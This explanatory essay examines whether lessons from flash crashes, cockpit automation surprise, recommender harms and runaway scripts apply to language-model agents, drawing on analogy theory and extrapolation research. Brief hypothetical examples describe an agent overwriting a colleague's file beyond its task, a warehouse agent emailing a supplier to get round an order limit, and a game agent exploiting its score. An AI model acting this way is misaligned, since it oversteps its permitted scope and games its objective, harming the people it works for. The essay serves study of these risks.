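# Whether lessons from past automation failures apply to language-model agents

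## The four kinds of past failure and the agents they are compared with

A language-model agent is a computer program that carries out a task by running a language model repeatedly and turning its output into actions, such as searching the web, editing files or sending messages. The person who sets the task describes a goal and leaves the steps open. Such agents are new, but trading firms, airlines, online platforms and the engineers who run large computer systems have for decades used automation that acts without a person approving each step, and people often documented its failures. How much of what they learned applies to agents matters in practice because people now give agents similar work, such as placing orders, changing databases and choosing what somebody reads.

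### The parts of an agent

The main component of a language-model agent is the model, a neural network that continues the text it is given. Developers train it on a very large amount of writing and then train it further to follow instructions. The model only produces text, and ordinary software around it does everything else. The instructions are also text, made up of standing instructions from the developer or operator and the user's request. The tools are functions that the software can run, such as a web search or a file editor, and each comes with a short description of what it does and how to call it.

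The loop turns a chatbot into an agent. Whenever the model's output contains a tool call, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. In the simplest case, memory is this growing text. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so the software may cut or summarise the older parts, and many agents also keep notes in files for later tasks. Permissions are the accounts, passwords and access rights that the tools use. They limit what the agent can do, regardless of its instructions.

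*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a literature review to show what changes when a system becomes more agentic. With a search engine, the user types the queries, opens the papers, looks through their bibliographies, keeps notes and edits the text. With a more agentic system, the user names a topic and the system goes through the literature on its own. The user would not need to specify which papers are relevant, and would not be able to.

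Suppose a researcher asks an agent to review recent work on autopilot errors and save two pages in her team's shared folder. The software combines the standing instructions, the tool descriptions and her request into one text and runs the model on it. The model outputs a search call. The software runs the search and adds twenty titles to the text, and the model then outputs a call to open one of the papers. The link is dead, so the software adds an error message instead of the paper, and the model outputs a search for another copy. Some rounds later, the model outputs a call to write a file, then a closing message with no tool call, and the loop stops.

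The agent's next step after the dead link came from the model, not from a rule written for that case, and it might differ on another run. A programmer scripting the same job would have had to foresee the dead link and code the script to stop or skip the paper. Because no rule fixes the agent's next step, the shared folder is also at risk. If the account can write there, it can very likely overwrite a colleague's file too, and the researcher's request did not mention her colleagues' files.

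### Four bodies of experience

A flash crash is a collapse in market prices that happens within minutes, with much of the trading done between computer programs. In the best-known one, on May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones index fell nearly 10%, according to the military news site Defense One (2015). Staff of the two US market regulators jointly investigated it and published a report, and financial economists have since studied the trading records. This kind of failure is a cascade, which grows because automated systems react to one another.

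Cases of automation surprise come mainly from aviation, where a pilot finds the automation doing something he did not expect and cannot readily explain. Government investigators publish long reports on serious accidents, and psychologists and engineers have for decades put pilots in simulators to see what confuses them. In *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (2025), David Woods, an engineer who has long worked on cockpit automation, summarises a recent re-analysis by Rayo and colleagues of eighteen aviation incidents and accidents. The re-analysis traces how mismatches between crew, automation and the actual situation developed and how crews resolved them.

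Recommender systems select the posts, videos or products that each user sees, usually by predicting what the user will click on or watch. A click is a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that the system optimises in place of what people want. Academic researchers and the platforms study the effects with field experiments, in which they change the feed for some users and compare them with users whose feed is unchanged. These systems can cause harm even when the code has no fault. Chan and colleagues note that even a simple predictive algorithm, depending on how its developers train it, can shift users' interests instead of getting better at predicting them.

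Runaway execution, one of the four kinds, occurs when a script or other routine program repeats or completes a harmful action faster than people can notice and stop it. Most of what outsiders know about such failures comes from postmortems, which engineers write after an outage or data loss to prevent a recurrence. Sometimes a regulator also investigates, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission did after faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out a large number of unintended orders in 2012.

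These records are not equally trustworthy. An accident report examines one event in depth, but investigators wrote it because something went badly wrong, so it gives little idea of how often the same automation worked. A simulator study or field experiment can isolate a cause, but only one that the researchers thought to vary. Companies write postmortems about their own failures and choose which ones to publish. Recommender harms build up across many people over months or years, so there is no single event to investigate.

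The four also differ in how they work. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, separate rule-based systems, which follow hand-written if-then rules, from systems that learn from data. They place airline autopilots and the automation of nuclear power plants in the rule-based group. Rule-based systems do well in predictable settings but often badly in novel ones. Learned systems have further weaknesses, including vulnerability to inputs designed to fool them and to tampering with their training data. Scripts are also rule-based, but modern recommender systems mostly learn from data, as language models do, so past automation cannot be treated as a single category when comparing it with agents.

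### Earlier warnings from machines

People were drawing lessons about thinking machines from simpler ones well before any of these four records existed. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, warned against handing decisions to machines in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). In the 1954 revision, he wrote that a decision-making machine that cannot learn "will be completely literal-minded", and that people should examine the laws of its action before letting it decide anything about their conduct. He worried that a machine that can learn, by contrast, would not be obliged to decide as people would have. He illustrated the first danger with the fairy tale of a monkey's paw that grants a wish to the letter, and the second with that of a djinn in a bottle that has ideas of its own.

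Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, added that if a machine works faster than people can understand what it is doing, their criticism may arrive long after it could have helped. An off switch does not solve this, because the people who could use it may lack the information that would make them do so. One of his examples is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner may go bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The damage comes from a badly chosen goal and late news of the result, not from especially fast machinery, so the example fits a recommender system about as well as it fits a trading program.

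Wiener had hardly any accidents to go on, and relied on fables, an imaginary factory, and checkers programs that could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. The novelist Samuel Butler had imagined in the nineteenth century that machines might come to dominate people. Wiener thought the machines of Butler's time involved only power, while those of 1960 also involved some thinking and communication, so "we cannot transfer to these new devices the assumptions" of a generation earlier. His own warnings are now more than sixty years old, and we likewise need to check whether they apply to language-model agents.

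*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes a new fault, called "bursting", that engineers met when they moved from fixed controllers to adaptive ones, which estimate the plant's behaviour as they run. During a long calm stretch, the incoming signal carries too little information, and the estimates drift until the plant starts to oscillate. The oscillation provides enough information for the estimates to recover, and the plant settles down again. An operator who had worked only with simple thermostat-like controllers would never have seen this, and designers could not predict it because it appeared only when the controller was running the real plant.

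In *Superintelligence*, a book about machines far more intelligent than people, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) drew lessons from the 2010 flash crash. He wrote that simple components can interact in complicated and unexpected ways, and that a program will keep acting on a sensible assumption after the assumption has stopped being true. In the crash, the assumption was that heavy trading volume means a market with plenty of willing buyers and sellers. He also observed that an automatic stop ended the slide in prices, because its designers had foreseen that events might move too fast for people. Yet Bostrom called the episode a digression. He wrote that the programs involved were not especially intelligent and that the threat they created was "fundamentally different" from the one his book was about. He still thought the lessons useful, but he did not say how to tell which of them would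 also apply to machines far more intelligent than people.

Writers on autonomous weapons, which would select and attack targets on their own, have relied on past accidents more than anyone else. Defense One discussed the flash crash alongside the US Army's Patriot air defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 and killed their crews. Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, draws a general account of risk from such cases. It centres on damage potential, the harm a system could do after it starts to fail and before a person can correct it. This depends on how hazardous the task is and how long correction takes. A person can limit the damage if the machine stops for approval after each action. Someone who only watches and may step in offers less protection as the machine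 gets faster, and Scharre writes that an inattentive driver at motorway speed has "merely the illusion of control". He adds that identical systems share their flaws, so many may fail at once.

Some of his evidence came from ordinary aviation. All the onboard computers on eight F-22 fighter jets failed when the jets crossed the International Date Line on their first deployment to the Pacific. Everybody knew about the line, but testing had not revealed what the software would do there. According to AI and Faith, a group that writes on religion and artificial intelligence, his later book uses high-frequency trading as an analogy for autonomous weapons and retells the Knight Capital story.

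CNAS (2017) urged the US military to draw on its decades of experience with highly automated combat systems, citing the Patriot shootdowns as a reason. *Machine Failing* (2024) reviews four military cases, including the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain with an oil tanker, in which ten sailors died. The Navy initially blamed the crew, but later investigations pointed to problems with the ship's navigation software. The first explanation implies that crews need more training, while the second points to the software's design, so even a well-documented accident may not yield an agreed lesson.

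A remedy that works in one setting may also be unavailable in another. Stock exchanges now have circuit breakers, which suspend trading in a stock when its price moves too quickly. Battlefields have no equivalent, as Foreign Policy (2018) pointed out. The same fast interaction could happen in both places, but only the exchange has an operator who can halt everyone at once.

Woods now applies this tradition directly to AI agents. Drawing on Wiener, he restates literal-mindedness as a system's inability to tell whether its model of the world matches the world it is in, so that its actions fit the situation it represents rather than the real one. This covers much more than programs that follow a rule to the letter. Scharre used a narrower version, which assumed that autonomous systems do exactly what they are programmed to do and nothing else. He allowed only in a footnote that a future general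 AI might take in the wider context and adapt, probably with worse problems of its own. The agent that looked for another copy of the paper was already adapting to context in a small way.

### The question

A lesson from a failure consists of three claims about what caused it, under what conditions that cause operates, and what remedy works. The lesson transfers to a different kind of system if those claims also hold there. It may transfer only in part. With the circuit breaker, for example, the cause carries over to the battlefield but the remedy does not. The question is which lessons from flash crashes, automation surprises, recommender harms and runaway scripts transfer to language-model agents, and how much of each. Part of the disagreement is about agency. On the continuity view, past automation already had some agency and language-model agents have more. On the break view, these agents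 differ in kind from past automation, so its failures are weak evidence about them.

Whether agents repeat past automation failures is a separate question from whether they are safe overall. An agent could have none of the old faults and still do harm in a way that no autopilot or script could. It could also repeat an old fault exactly, which might be fairly good news, because engineers may have known the fix for thirty years. Overall safety also depends on how often agents fail, how much damage they do, and who or what would otherwise do the work. Aviation is the clearest example. Most of what is known about automation surprises comes from aviation, yet, as Scharre notes, autopilots have made air travel safer.

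## When a lesson from one kind of system applies to another

A lesson may hold only in part for a new system, so its claims about cause, conditions and remedy each need checking. In an invented example, a warehouse script runs every hour and orders more of any product whose recorded stock is below fifty boxes. Staff update the records by hand and do not work at weekends, so from Friday evening to Monday morning the script reads the same low figure for printer paper and orders it about sixty times. The manager identifies the cause as the script acting on out-of-date records. The conditions are that the script runs more often than staff update the records and does not account for its own earlier orders. As a remedy, she changes the online order form to accept only one order per product per day.

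A year later, she replaces the script with a language-model agent and tells it to keep the shelves stocked. The agent reads the same records, so the cause carries over. The conditions hold some of the time. If the agent's text or notes still include Friday's order, the model will probably take it into account, but if the software has cut that part of the text, it may not. The remedy carries over least well because the agent can also send email. When the form rejects a second order, the model's next output may be a message to the supplier. To restore the old protection, the manager would have to put the limit somewhere every order must pass through, such as the account that pays for them.

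A remedy for failures in one kind of system can also work in another where failures have different causes. A backup restores files whether a typing error in a script or an agent's decision deleted them. Measures that limit damage generally depend less on the cause of a failure than measures that prevent it.

### Arguments from analogy

Anyone who expects an agent to fail the way a script did is arguing by analogy. Paul Bartha's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013) reviews theories of such arguments. An argument by analogy compares a familiar system, the source, with a less familiar one, the target. The two are alike in some known ways and the source has a further feature, so the arguer concludes that the target plausibly has that feature too.

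Bartha uses terms that the economist John Maynard Keynes introduced in 1921. The positive analogy is the set of known similarities, and the negative analogy is the set of known differences. The neutral analogy consists of facts about the source that may or may not have a counterpart in the target. In the warehouse, the positive analogy includes the shared stock records, and the negative analogy includes the agent's access to email. Whether the agent will order the same paper repeatedly is not yet known, so that belongs to the neutral analogy.

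The philosopher of science Mary Hesse (1966) set out such arguments in a table with one column for each system. Each row pairs a feature of the source with its counterpart in the target, and relations within a column connect that system's features. Hesse required the relations in the source's column to be causal and the two systems to have some observable similarity. She rejected an analogy if the target was known to lack a property essential to the source. For example, physicists once modelled heat on the flow of a fluid. On Hesse's account, that analogy became unacceptable when they discovered that heat is not conserved, because conservation is central to the theory of fluids.

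Bartha thinks Hesse was broadly right but too strict. In 1749, Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with laboratory electricity, including its colour, its crooked path and its ability to melt metal. Pointed metal rods attract electricity in the laboratory, so he predicted that they would attract lightning too. He knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and attraction to pointed rods, yet his argument was reasonable, and he ended it by asking for the experiment. Bartha also objects that Hesse never defined "essential", and that a difference can be essential to one inference and irrelevant to another.

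Counting similarities and subtracting differences is not a reliable way to judge an analogy, because many of them are irrelevant. Bartha borrows an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. The relation "has the same colour as" between swans has the same logical properties as "is congruent with" between line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but nobody would conclude that congruent lines do. A similarity can even count against the conclusion. Biologists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which might suggest that there is simple life on Mars. Mars is colder now than it was 3.5 billion years ago, which makes it more like Antarctica, but cold hinders life, so this similarity makes life on Mars today less probable.

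Bartha's own theory, as he describes it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, has two conditions. In the source, the known similarities must be clearly connected to the feature the arguer wants to infer. There must also be reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the target, which means that no known difference breaks it. In his example, the square has the largest area among rectangles with the same perimeter, so one might guess that the cube has the largest volume among boxes with the same surface area. To assess the guess, a mathematician would list the assumptions in the proof about rectangles and check whether any is known to fail in three dimensions.

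The same procedure works for failures, with a causal explanation in place of the proof. The explanation for the sixty orders is that the records were out of date, the script ran often, and nothing checked for earlier orders. The script's programming language is not part of that explanation, so the fact that an agent is built differently is not enough to reject the lesson. Agents differ from scripts in many ways, including the four characteristics Chan and colleagues use to describe agency, but a difference weakens a lesson only if it changes something the lesson depends on.

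Whether an analogy is strong enough also depends on what it is used to conclude. Bartha distinguishes the claim that something is probable to some degree from the claim that it deserves investigation. In 1785, the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have inhabitants because they, like the Earth, orbit the sun and turn on an axis. Susan Stebbing, a twentieth-century logician, found this suggestive because Reid claimed so little. John Stuart Mill appears to have rejected it because people knew almost nothing about the other conditions that might matter. In the warehouse, the sixty orders are a good reason to test the new agent over a weekend, but a poor basis for predicting how many duplicate orders it will send in a year.

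The philosopher John Norton doubts that any general rule for good analogies exists. He argues that a good analogy depends on particular facts about the systems it compares. Galileo saw points of light on the moon ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight and inferred that the moon has mountains. His inference was justified because light and shadow behave the same way there as on Earth. Bartha replies that this gives little guidance when nobody yet knows what the two systems have in common, as is often the case. But if Norton is even partly right, no single answer covers whether lessons from past automation failures apply to agents, and each type of failure needs its own comparison.

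Analogies can also mislead researchers for years. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought atoms gave off light as tuning forks give off sound, so they searched the lines in the spectrum for the patterns a vibrating fork would produce. Quantum theory later explained the lines differently. Similarly, an investigator who expects agents to fail like autopilots may look mainly for confused supervisors, find some, and overlook other causes.

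### The extrapolator's circle

Applying Bartha's conditions requires knowing something about the target, but people usually extrapolate because they know too little about it. The philosopher Daniel Steel examined this difficulty in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), a book about biology and social science. Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* reviews the book and applies its ideas to research on language models. The simplest policy is to assume that a finding carries over unless there is a known reason it should not. Trott objects that this makes extrapolation easiest to justify when people know least, because they then know of few differences between the systems.

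A more careful researcher would first check that the same mechanism operates in both systems, but this check creates a problem called the extrapolator's circle. Suppose that in one population X causes Z and Z causes Y. To confirm that this mechanism also exists in a second population, she would have to show that X causes Z and Z causes Y there too. She would then already know that X leads to Y in the second population, and would not need the study of the first population.

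Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, separates three levels at which populations can differ. Suppose the effect of smaller classes on pupils' results is b + gW, where W is the quality of the teachers, b is the part of the effect that does not depend on them, and g is how much each extra unit of quality adds. If two school districts differ only in W, a researcher can measure W in both and correct for the difference. That correction gives a wrong answer if the districts differ in g. Khosrowi's example is extra lessons, which may help pupils in one place but harm them in another where classmates look down on anyone who needs them. At the deepest level, the causal route from smaller classes to better results may be missing in the second district, in which case smaller classes have no effect on results there.

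Agents can differ from older automation at each of these levels. If a script sent ten orders a minute and an agent sends two, the manager can adjust the script's figures with simple arithmetic. But if the agent responds to a rejected order by emailing the supplier, it can affect outcomes in a way the script could not, and adjusting the script's figures won't account for that.

Steel avoids the circle by comparing the two mechanisms only at the stages where they are likely to differ, a method he calls comparative process tracing. His main example is aflatoxin B1, a poison produced by mould. It causes cancer in rats, but researchers had not found that effect in mice. People exposed to it had more liver cancer, but many were also infected with hepatitis B, which also causes liver cancer, and experimenting on people would have been unethical. So researchers compared how the three species break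 the poison down. The first phase was similar in all three. In the second, mice made the poison harmless very effectively, while rats and humans did not. Human cells in the laboratory also developed the same type of mutation as the cells of living rats. The researchers concluded that rats were the better guide to humans, without having traced the whole process in a human body.

Khosrowi explains why comparing the species at one late stage can be enough. If every effect of the poison on cancer passes through that stage, and exposure changes it in both species, then any earlier differences did not block the effect. He notes that the philosopher Julian Reiss has questioned whether the aflatoxin researchers escaped the circle. *Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing* (2022) presents Steel's method as a more detailed version of older reasoning by analogy, and suggests that some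 extrapolations may succeed without it.

Language-model agents have a stage of this kind. A model can arrive at a harmful step in many ways, and outsiders can rarely reconstruct how, but the step takes effect only when the surrounding software runs a tool with an account's permissions. If the old script's account and the agent's account can both delete the customer database, a lesson about limiting permissions applies to both systems. Steel's method establishes that a cause matters in the target system but not how large its effect is, so this comparison can't be used to estimate how often an agent would delete the database.

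Khosrowi's main objection concerns predicting effects that have not happened yet. The aflatoxin researchers wanted to explain cancers that doctors had already seen in people exposed to the poison. But a government planning to hand out mosquito nets in a region for the first time has to predict their effect. In some places people have used such nets for fishing, and if nobody in the region has ever received a free net, local statistics cannot show whether people will hang them properly. Khosrowi suggests testing parts of the mechanism separately, for example by exposing local mosquitoes to the insecticide and asking residents what they would do with a net.

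Developers of agents have the advantage that they can run an agent thousands of times on a copy of the warehouse's software without harming anyone. These tests can reveal most of the common failures on short tasks. They help much less with rare failures, or with failures that arise only in a live market or among staff who have come to rely on the agent. The adaptive controllers that suddenly began to oscillate did so only when they were running a real plant.

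Introducing a new system can also change the conditions that a lesson assumed. Steel cites an irrigation project in a Malaysian village that allowed farmers to grow two rice crops a year instead of one. At first nearly everyone was better off. But landowners now had to harvest quickly to plant the second crop, and they found that renting machines was better than hiring labourers. Wages fell, and landowners no longer had a reason to give the feasts and bonuses they had used to secure workers. Similarly, if the warehouse's agent works well for six months, the manager may reassign the clerk who used to notice odd deliveries.

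### How much weight to give the past

People who disagree about how similar agents are to past automation partly disagree about how much weight to give the record of past automation. Suppose past systems failed in 2 of 1,000 deployments and a new system has failed in 0 of 20. We can count each past deployment as a fraction a of a new one, where a ranges from 0 (the past record is ignored) to 1 (it counts in full).

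The calculation also needs a starting assumption. A uniform prior treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely before any evidence comes in. After f failures in n deployments, the expected failure rate is then (f + 1)/(n + 2), as if one failure and one success had been added to the count. The discounted past adds 2a failures in 1,000a deployments, and the new system adds 0 in 20. The expected failure rate is therefore

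(1 + 2a)/(22 + 1000a).

| Weight a | The 1,000 past deployments count as | Expected failure rate | Rate that the true rate has a 5% chance of exceeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| 0.1 | 100 | 1.0% | 3% |
| 0.01 | 10 | 3.2% | 9% |
| 0 | 0 | 4.5% | 13% |

Someone who dismisses the past record because agents are completely different has chosen a = 0. The expected failure rate is then about fifteen times as high as at a = 1, and the range of plausible rates is far wider, because twenty deployments without a failure are too few to show much. The new system would need about 340 failure-free deployments in a row to bring the expected rate down to 0.3% on its own record. Dismissing the past record therefore leaves people not knowing how safe the new system is, which is no reason to feel reassured.

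The 4.5% comes mostly from the prior. Another common prior, which adds half a failure and half a success, lowers the estimate at a = 0 to 2.4%, but lowers the estimate at a = 1 only from 0.29% to 0.24%. Discarding the past data can also lower the estimate. If past systems had failed in 200 of 1,000 deployments, the expected rate would be about 20% at a = 1 and still 4.5% at a = 0. The lower estimate would be weak evidence of safety, because it would rest on the same twenty deployments, and the true rate could still easily be 10%.

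A single weight can only make the past count for less, so it cannot express a belief that the new system is worse than the old one. Comparing mechanisms sometimes supports such a belief. Trott mentions that aflatoxin caused more of one kind of DNA damage in human cells than in rat cells, so the effect in rats may be a lower limit for the effect in humans. He adds that the human cells were in a dish and the rat cells in living animals, which might explain the difference. There is also no formula for the weight a, which has to come from the kind of comparison that Bartha and Steel describe. It may be high for a lesson about permissions and low for one about how supervisors misread a display.

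### What accident records leave out

Real accident records usually lack a figure like the 1,000 deployments in the invented example, because they cover only cases that ended in an accident. Suppose investigators find that the supervisor was looking elsewhere in 80 of 100 accidents. The accident reports alone can't show whether inattention is linked to accidents, because that depends on how often supervisors look elsewhere during uneventful shifts. If they do so in 80% of those shifts too, accidents are no more frequent when the supervisor is looking elsewhere. If they do so in only 20%, accidents are about sixteen times as frequent when the supervisor is looking elsewhere.

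Choosing cases by their outcome therefore also weakens the causal part of a lesson. This affects the aviation re-analysis that Woods summarises somewhat less, because it also covers how crews resolved mismatches, but it still leaves out flights on which nothing went wrong. Records also miss harms that nobody has noticed yet, which is a particular problem for systems that learn from data. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) point out in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* that people often recognise the harms of these systems only after they have occurred.

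Successful repairs create a second bias. Once engineers fix a fault, it stops causing accidents, so people who study recent accidents rarely see it. They may conclude that the fault is rare in general, although it is rare only where the fix is in place. In the warehouse, ten years without a duplicate order would be weak evidence that an agent able to order by email will avoid duplicates, because the order form's limit prevented them.

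This can reverse the result of the discounting example. Suppose a safeguard in the past systems stopped 24 of every 25 failures. Without it, there would have been 50 failures instead of the 2 recorded. If the new system lacks the safeguard, the relevant past record is 50 failures in 1,000 deployments, and at a = 1 the expected rate is 51/1022, or about 5%. That is slightly higher than the rate for someone who ignores the past. Anyone who uses an old safety record therefore has to ask which safeguards produced it and whether the new system has them.

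The people who run a system may have forgotten what its safeguards are for. Williams and Yampolskiy describe research on how organisations with good safety records become complacent, and how operators gradually depart from written procedures to work more efficiently. A check that has caught nothing for years looks like wasted time, especially to somebody redesigning the job for an agent. Some safeguards were never written down, such as a clerk's habit of phoning the supplier about an unusually large order.

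Cases of past automation failure were selected by their outcome, which makes old automation look more dangerous than it was. Faults that were repaired tend to drop out of the record, so some dangers look smaller than they are. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out. Collections of agent incidents also select cases by outcome, so any resemblance between old and new reports may arise partly because people decide in the same way which failures to write down.

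## Agency as a matter of degree or as a break

The continuity view and the break view each rest on an argument with some premises much stronger than others. Both arguments use "agency" to mean the capacity to pursue a goal by acting on the world with little human direction. It does not imply consciousness or moral responsibility. Chan and colleagues exclude both from their account and insist that people remain responsible for what agentic systems do. They chose the word to counter the view that developers fully control how their software behaves, which they think is wrong for systems that learn from data.

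### The argument from degrees

The argument for the continuity view has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Agency consists of characteristics that come in degrees.
2. Past automation had some of each characteristic.
3. The failures of past automation followed from these characteristics.
4. Lessons from those failures therefore apply to language-model agents in proportion to how much of each characteristic agents have.

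Chan and colleagues supply the characteristics used in this argument, though they do not make the whole argument themselves. Underspecification is the degree to which a system can accomplish a goal without concrete instructions on how. Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world without a person intervening. Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if it was designed or trained to achieve a particular quantifiable objective. Long-term planning is the degree to which it was designed or trained to make decisions that depend on one another over time, or to predict far ahead. The more of these characteristics a system has, especially in combination, the more agency it has.

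Other researchers divide agency up differently. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) uses interactivity, autonomy, adaptability and a normative condition. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of 21 scholarly works, collects a longer list, including "temporal coherence", a term that a single author had recently coined. If researchers can add and drop characteristics like this, the claim that an autopilot has a third as much agency as a language-model agent is meaningless. But the continuity view does not require such totals. It requires characteristics that help explain failures, and engineers can compare systems on each one separately, as a doctor compares two patients' weight and blood pressure without adding them up.

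*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) treats agency as a matter of degree above a minimum. To count as an agent, a system must have at least partial forms of five elements: a standing intent, perception of its situation, appraisal of what is significant, a constrained choice of action, and revision after feedback. The warehouse script that ordered printer paper every hour would probably fall below this minimum, since it did not revise anything after feedback. Someone can therefore accept that agency comes in degrees and still hold that some past automation had none.

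We can check the premise that past automation had some of each characteristic by rating typical systems on all four. The ratings in this table are the author's judgement, not measurements.

| System | Underspecification | Directness of impact | Goal-directedness | Long-term planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled script | None | High | Low | None |
| Autopilot | Low | High | Medium | Low |
| Trading algorithm | Medium | High | High | Low to medium |
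| Feed recommender | Medium | Medium to high | High | Low, or medium if its developers train it on long-run use |
| Language-model agent | High | Low to high, depending on its permissions | Medium | Medium to high |

The autopilot rates low on underspecification because the crew selects a heading or altitude and engineers wrote the rules that turn it into control movements. A trading algorithm has more discretion, since it may decide when to place orders and how large to make them. A recommender selects posts without anyone approving each one, but its effect on a user still depends on what she decides to read. The language-model agent gets only a medium rating for goal-directedness because the definition requires a quantifiable objective, and an instruction such as "keep the shelves stocked" is not one. A feed that maximises clicks rates higher than the agent on this characteristic.

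The premise therefore holds only loosely. Most past automation combined high directness with low underspecification and little planning, so we can learn a lot from its record about machines that act without human intervention, but much less about machines that also work out for themselves how to reach a goal over many steps. Chan and colleagues emphasize combinations of characteristics, which makes this gap more serious, because some failures may occur only when several characteristics are high at once.

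The closest past example of such a combination is a recommender built with reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can over time. Meta, YouTube and Spotify had all deployed such recommenders by the time Chan and colleagues wrote. The recommenders' designers did not specify which sequence of posts would keep somebody watching. Relevant experience therefore exists, but the companies hold much of it, and outsiders find it hard to tell what a feed caused.

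### Bugs and factory robots

The premise that past failures followed from agency is the weakest of the three. Chan and colleagues themselves treat agency as distinct from mistakes and bugs. Software defects caused Knight Capital's unintended orders and the failure of F-22 computers at the International Date Line, and programmers would have corrected both defects had they known about them. Accidents like these make up a large part of the record for scripts and trading programs, and they may offer no lessons about agency.

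A defender of continuity can answer that agency affects how much harm a bug does, even when it played no part in causing the bug. In the warehouse, out-of-date records started the failure, and directness of impact let it grow to sixty orders. If a clerk had needed to press a button for each order, the supplier would probably have received one or two. This answer is reasonable, but it narrows the premise to the claim that the characteristics explain how far many failures spread and only sometimes why they began.

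In some cases, a characteristic of agency does explain how a failure began. Developers trained one system to maximise its score in a boat-racing video game, and it left the track and kept circling to collect points. The scoring code worked as written. The failure came from goal-directedness combined with a badly chosen objective, so it is evidence about agency, unlike a failure caused by a software defect.

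Many factory robots work for long periods without an operator. Chan and colleagues call them autonomous but deny that they have agency, because they stay inside the factory and affect only the intended outcome, such as the product. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of their account. They decline to define agency as a yes-or-no property, and they write that autonomy corresponds most closely to directness of impact, which is one of their four characteristics of agency. By those definitions, a welding robot should have a little agency. *Extended Creativity* (2025), a framework for creative work that people do with AI, has the same tension, because it places agency on a continuum but holds that a highly autonomous system may lack agency if its actions have no meaningful impact on the creative setting around it.

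The denial makes more sense as a remark about factories. A robot arm that strikes a worker has affected something other than the product, but nobody would conclude that it acquired agency at that moment. The accident happened because the worker was within reach, and a fence around the robot prevents such accidents regardless of how its software selects the next movement. Agency therefore explains neither this serious failure nor its reliable remedy.

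The conclusion that lessons apply in proportion to agency is also wrong as stated, because an increase in one characteristic of agency can make an old failure less likely. The warehouse agent is less likely than the script to repeat an order, partly because nobody has to specify how it should handle earlier orders. The same freedom makes the agent more likely to act outside its task. As underspecification increases, the lesson about repeated orders therefore becomes less relevant, while the lesson about acting outside the task becomes more relevant.

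The continuity view is still defensible if its defenders drop the claim that lessons apply in proportion to a system's degree of agency. For each lesson, they would instead identify the characteristic that the cause of the past failure depends on and check whether agents have more or less of it. This is close to Bartha's rule for analogies, with a short list of things to check first.

### Ratings of actual systems

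*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) gives a second graded account of agency. It rates real systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, and adapts its autonomy levels from the car industry's scale for driving automation. At autonomy level 0, a system acts only as its principal (the person or group it works for) dictates. At level 5, it performs all tasks without oversight.

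Efficacy combines how much control an agent has in its environment with how consequential that environment is. An agent scores 3 if it has limited control over physical objects, or intermediate control in a setting where it acts only through people. Goal complexity runs from having no goal to generating new goals without limit. Generality runs from no ability in any domain to ability across the full range of human cognitive tasks. They applied the scales to four systems: AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go; the original ChatGPT; Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools; and Waymo's driverless car.

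| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The language-model agent rates higher than the car only in generality, and the car, a specialised machine, matches or exceeds it on the other three scales. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a 2024 model, and newer agents would very likely get a higher rating for autonomy. The comparison still supports the continuity view's claim that agency did not begin with language models. It also shows that ratings give little information about failures, since nobody would expect an office agent to fail the way a car does.

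Live computer systems fit poorly into Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy scale, which matters for comparing agents with scripts. The scale divides environments into simulated ones, which people can often reset, physical ones, and mediated ones, where an agent affects the world only through people. An agent that deletes a customer database does so without acting through people or touching a physical object, yet the loss may be permanent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call their scheme initial guidance and suggest that considering speed, scale and reversibility might improve it. Engineers write about these same factors when a script has destroyed data.

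They also point out that the same model can have very different profiles depending on its tools and surroundings. The research agent that saves two pages in a shared folder would have low efficacy if it could only read the folder, and a manager could raise that efficacy within minutes by giving the account permission to write. Three of the four ratings thus depend heavily on how people deploy a model. The fourth, generality, comes mostly from training, so most of it remains when a manager takes away the tools. An argument for a break between agents and past automation would do best to start from generality.

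### The argument from a break

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel illustrate lower and higher generality with definitions from other researchers. In 1999, the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge described software agents that have "a repertoire of actions" available to them. In 2023, Shavit and colleagues described agentic systems that pursue goals over a long period "without their behavior having been specified in advance". On the break view, the systems that fit these two descriptions differ in kind:

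1. Past automation selected from a fixed repertoire of actions.
2. Language-model agents compose new means from general knowledge, and they can represent rules, tests and supervisors.
3. People therefore cannot list the failures of agents by studying past automation.
4. The record of past automation is therefore weak evidence about agents.

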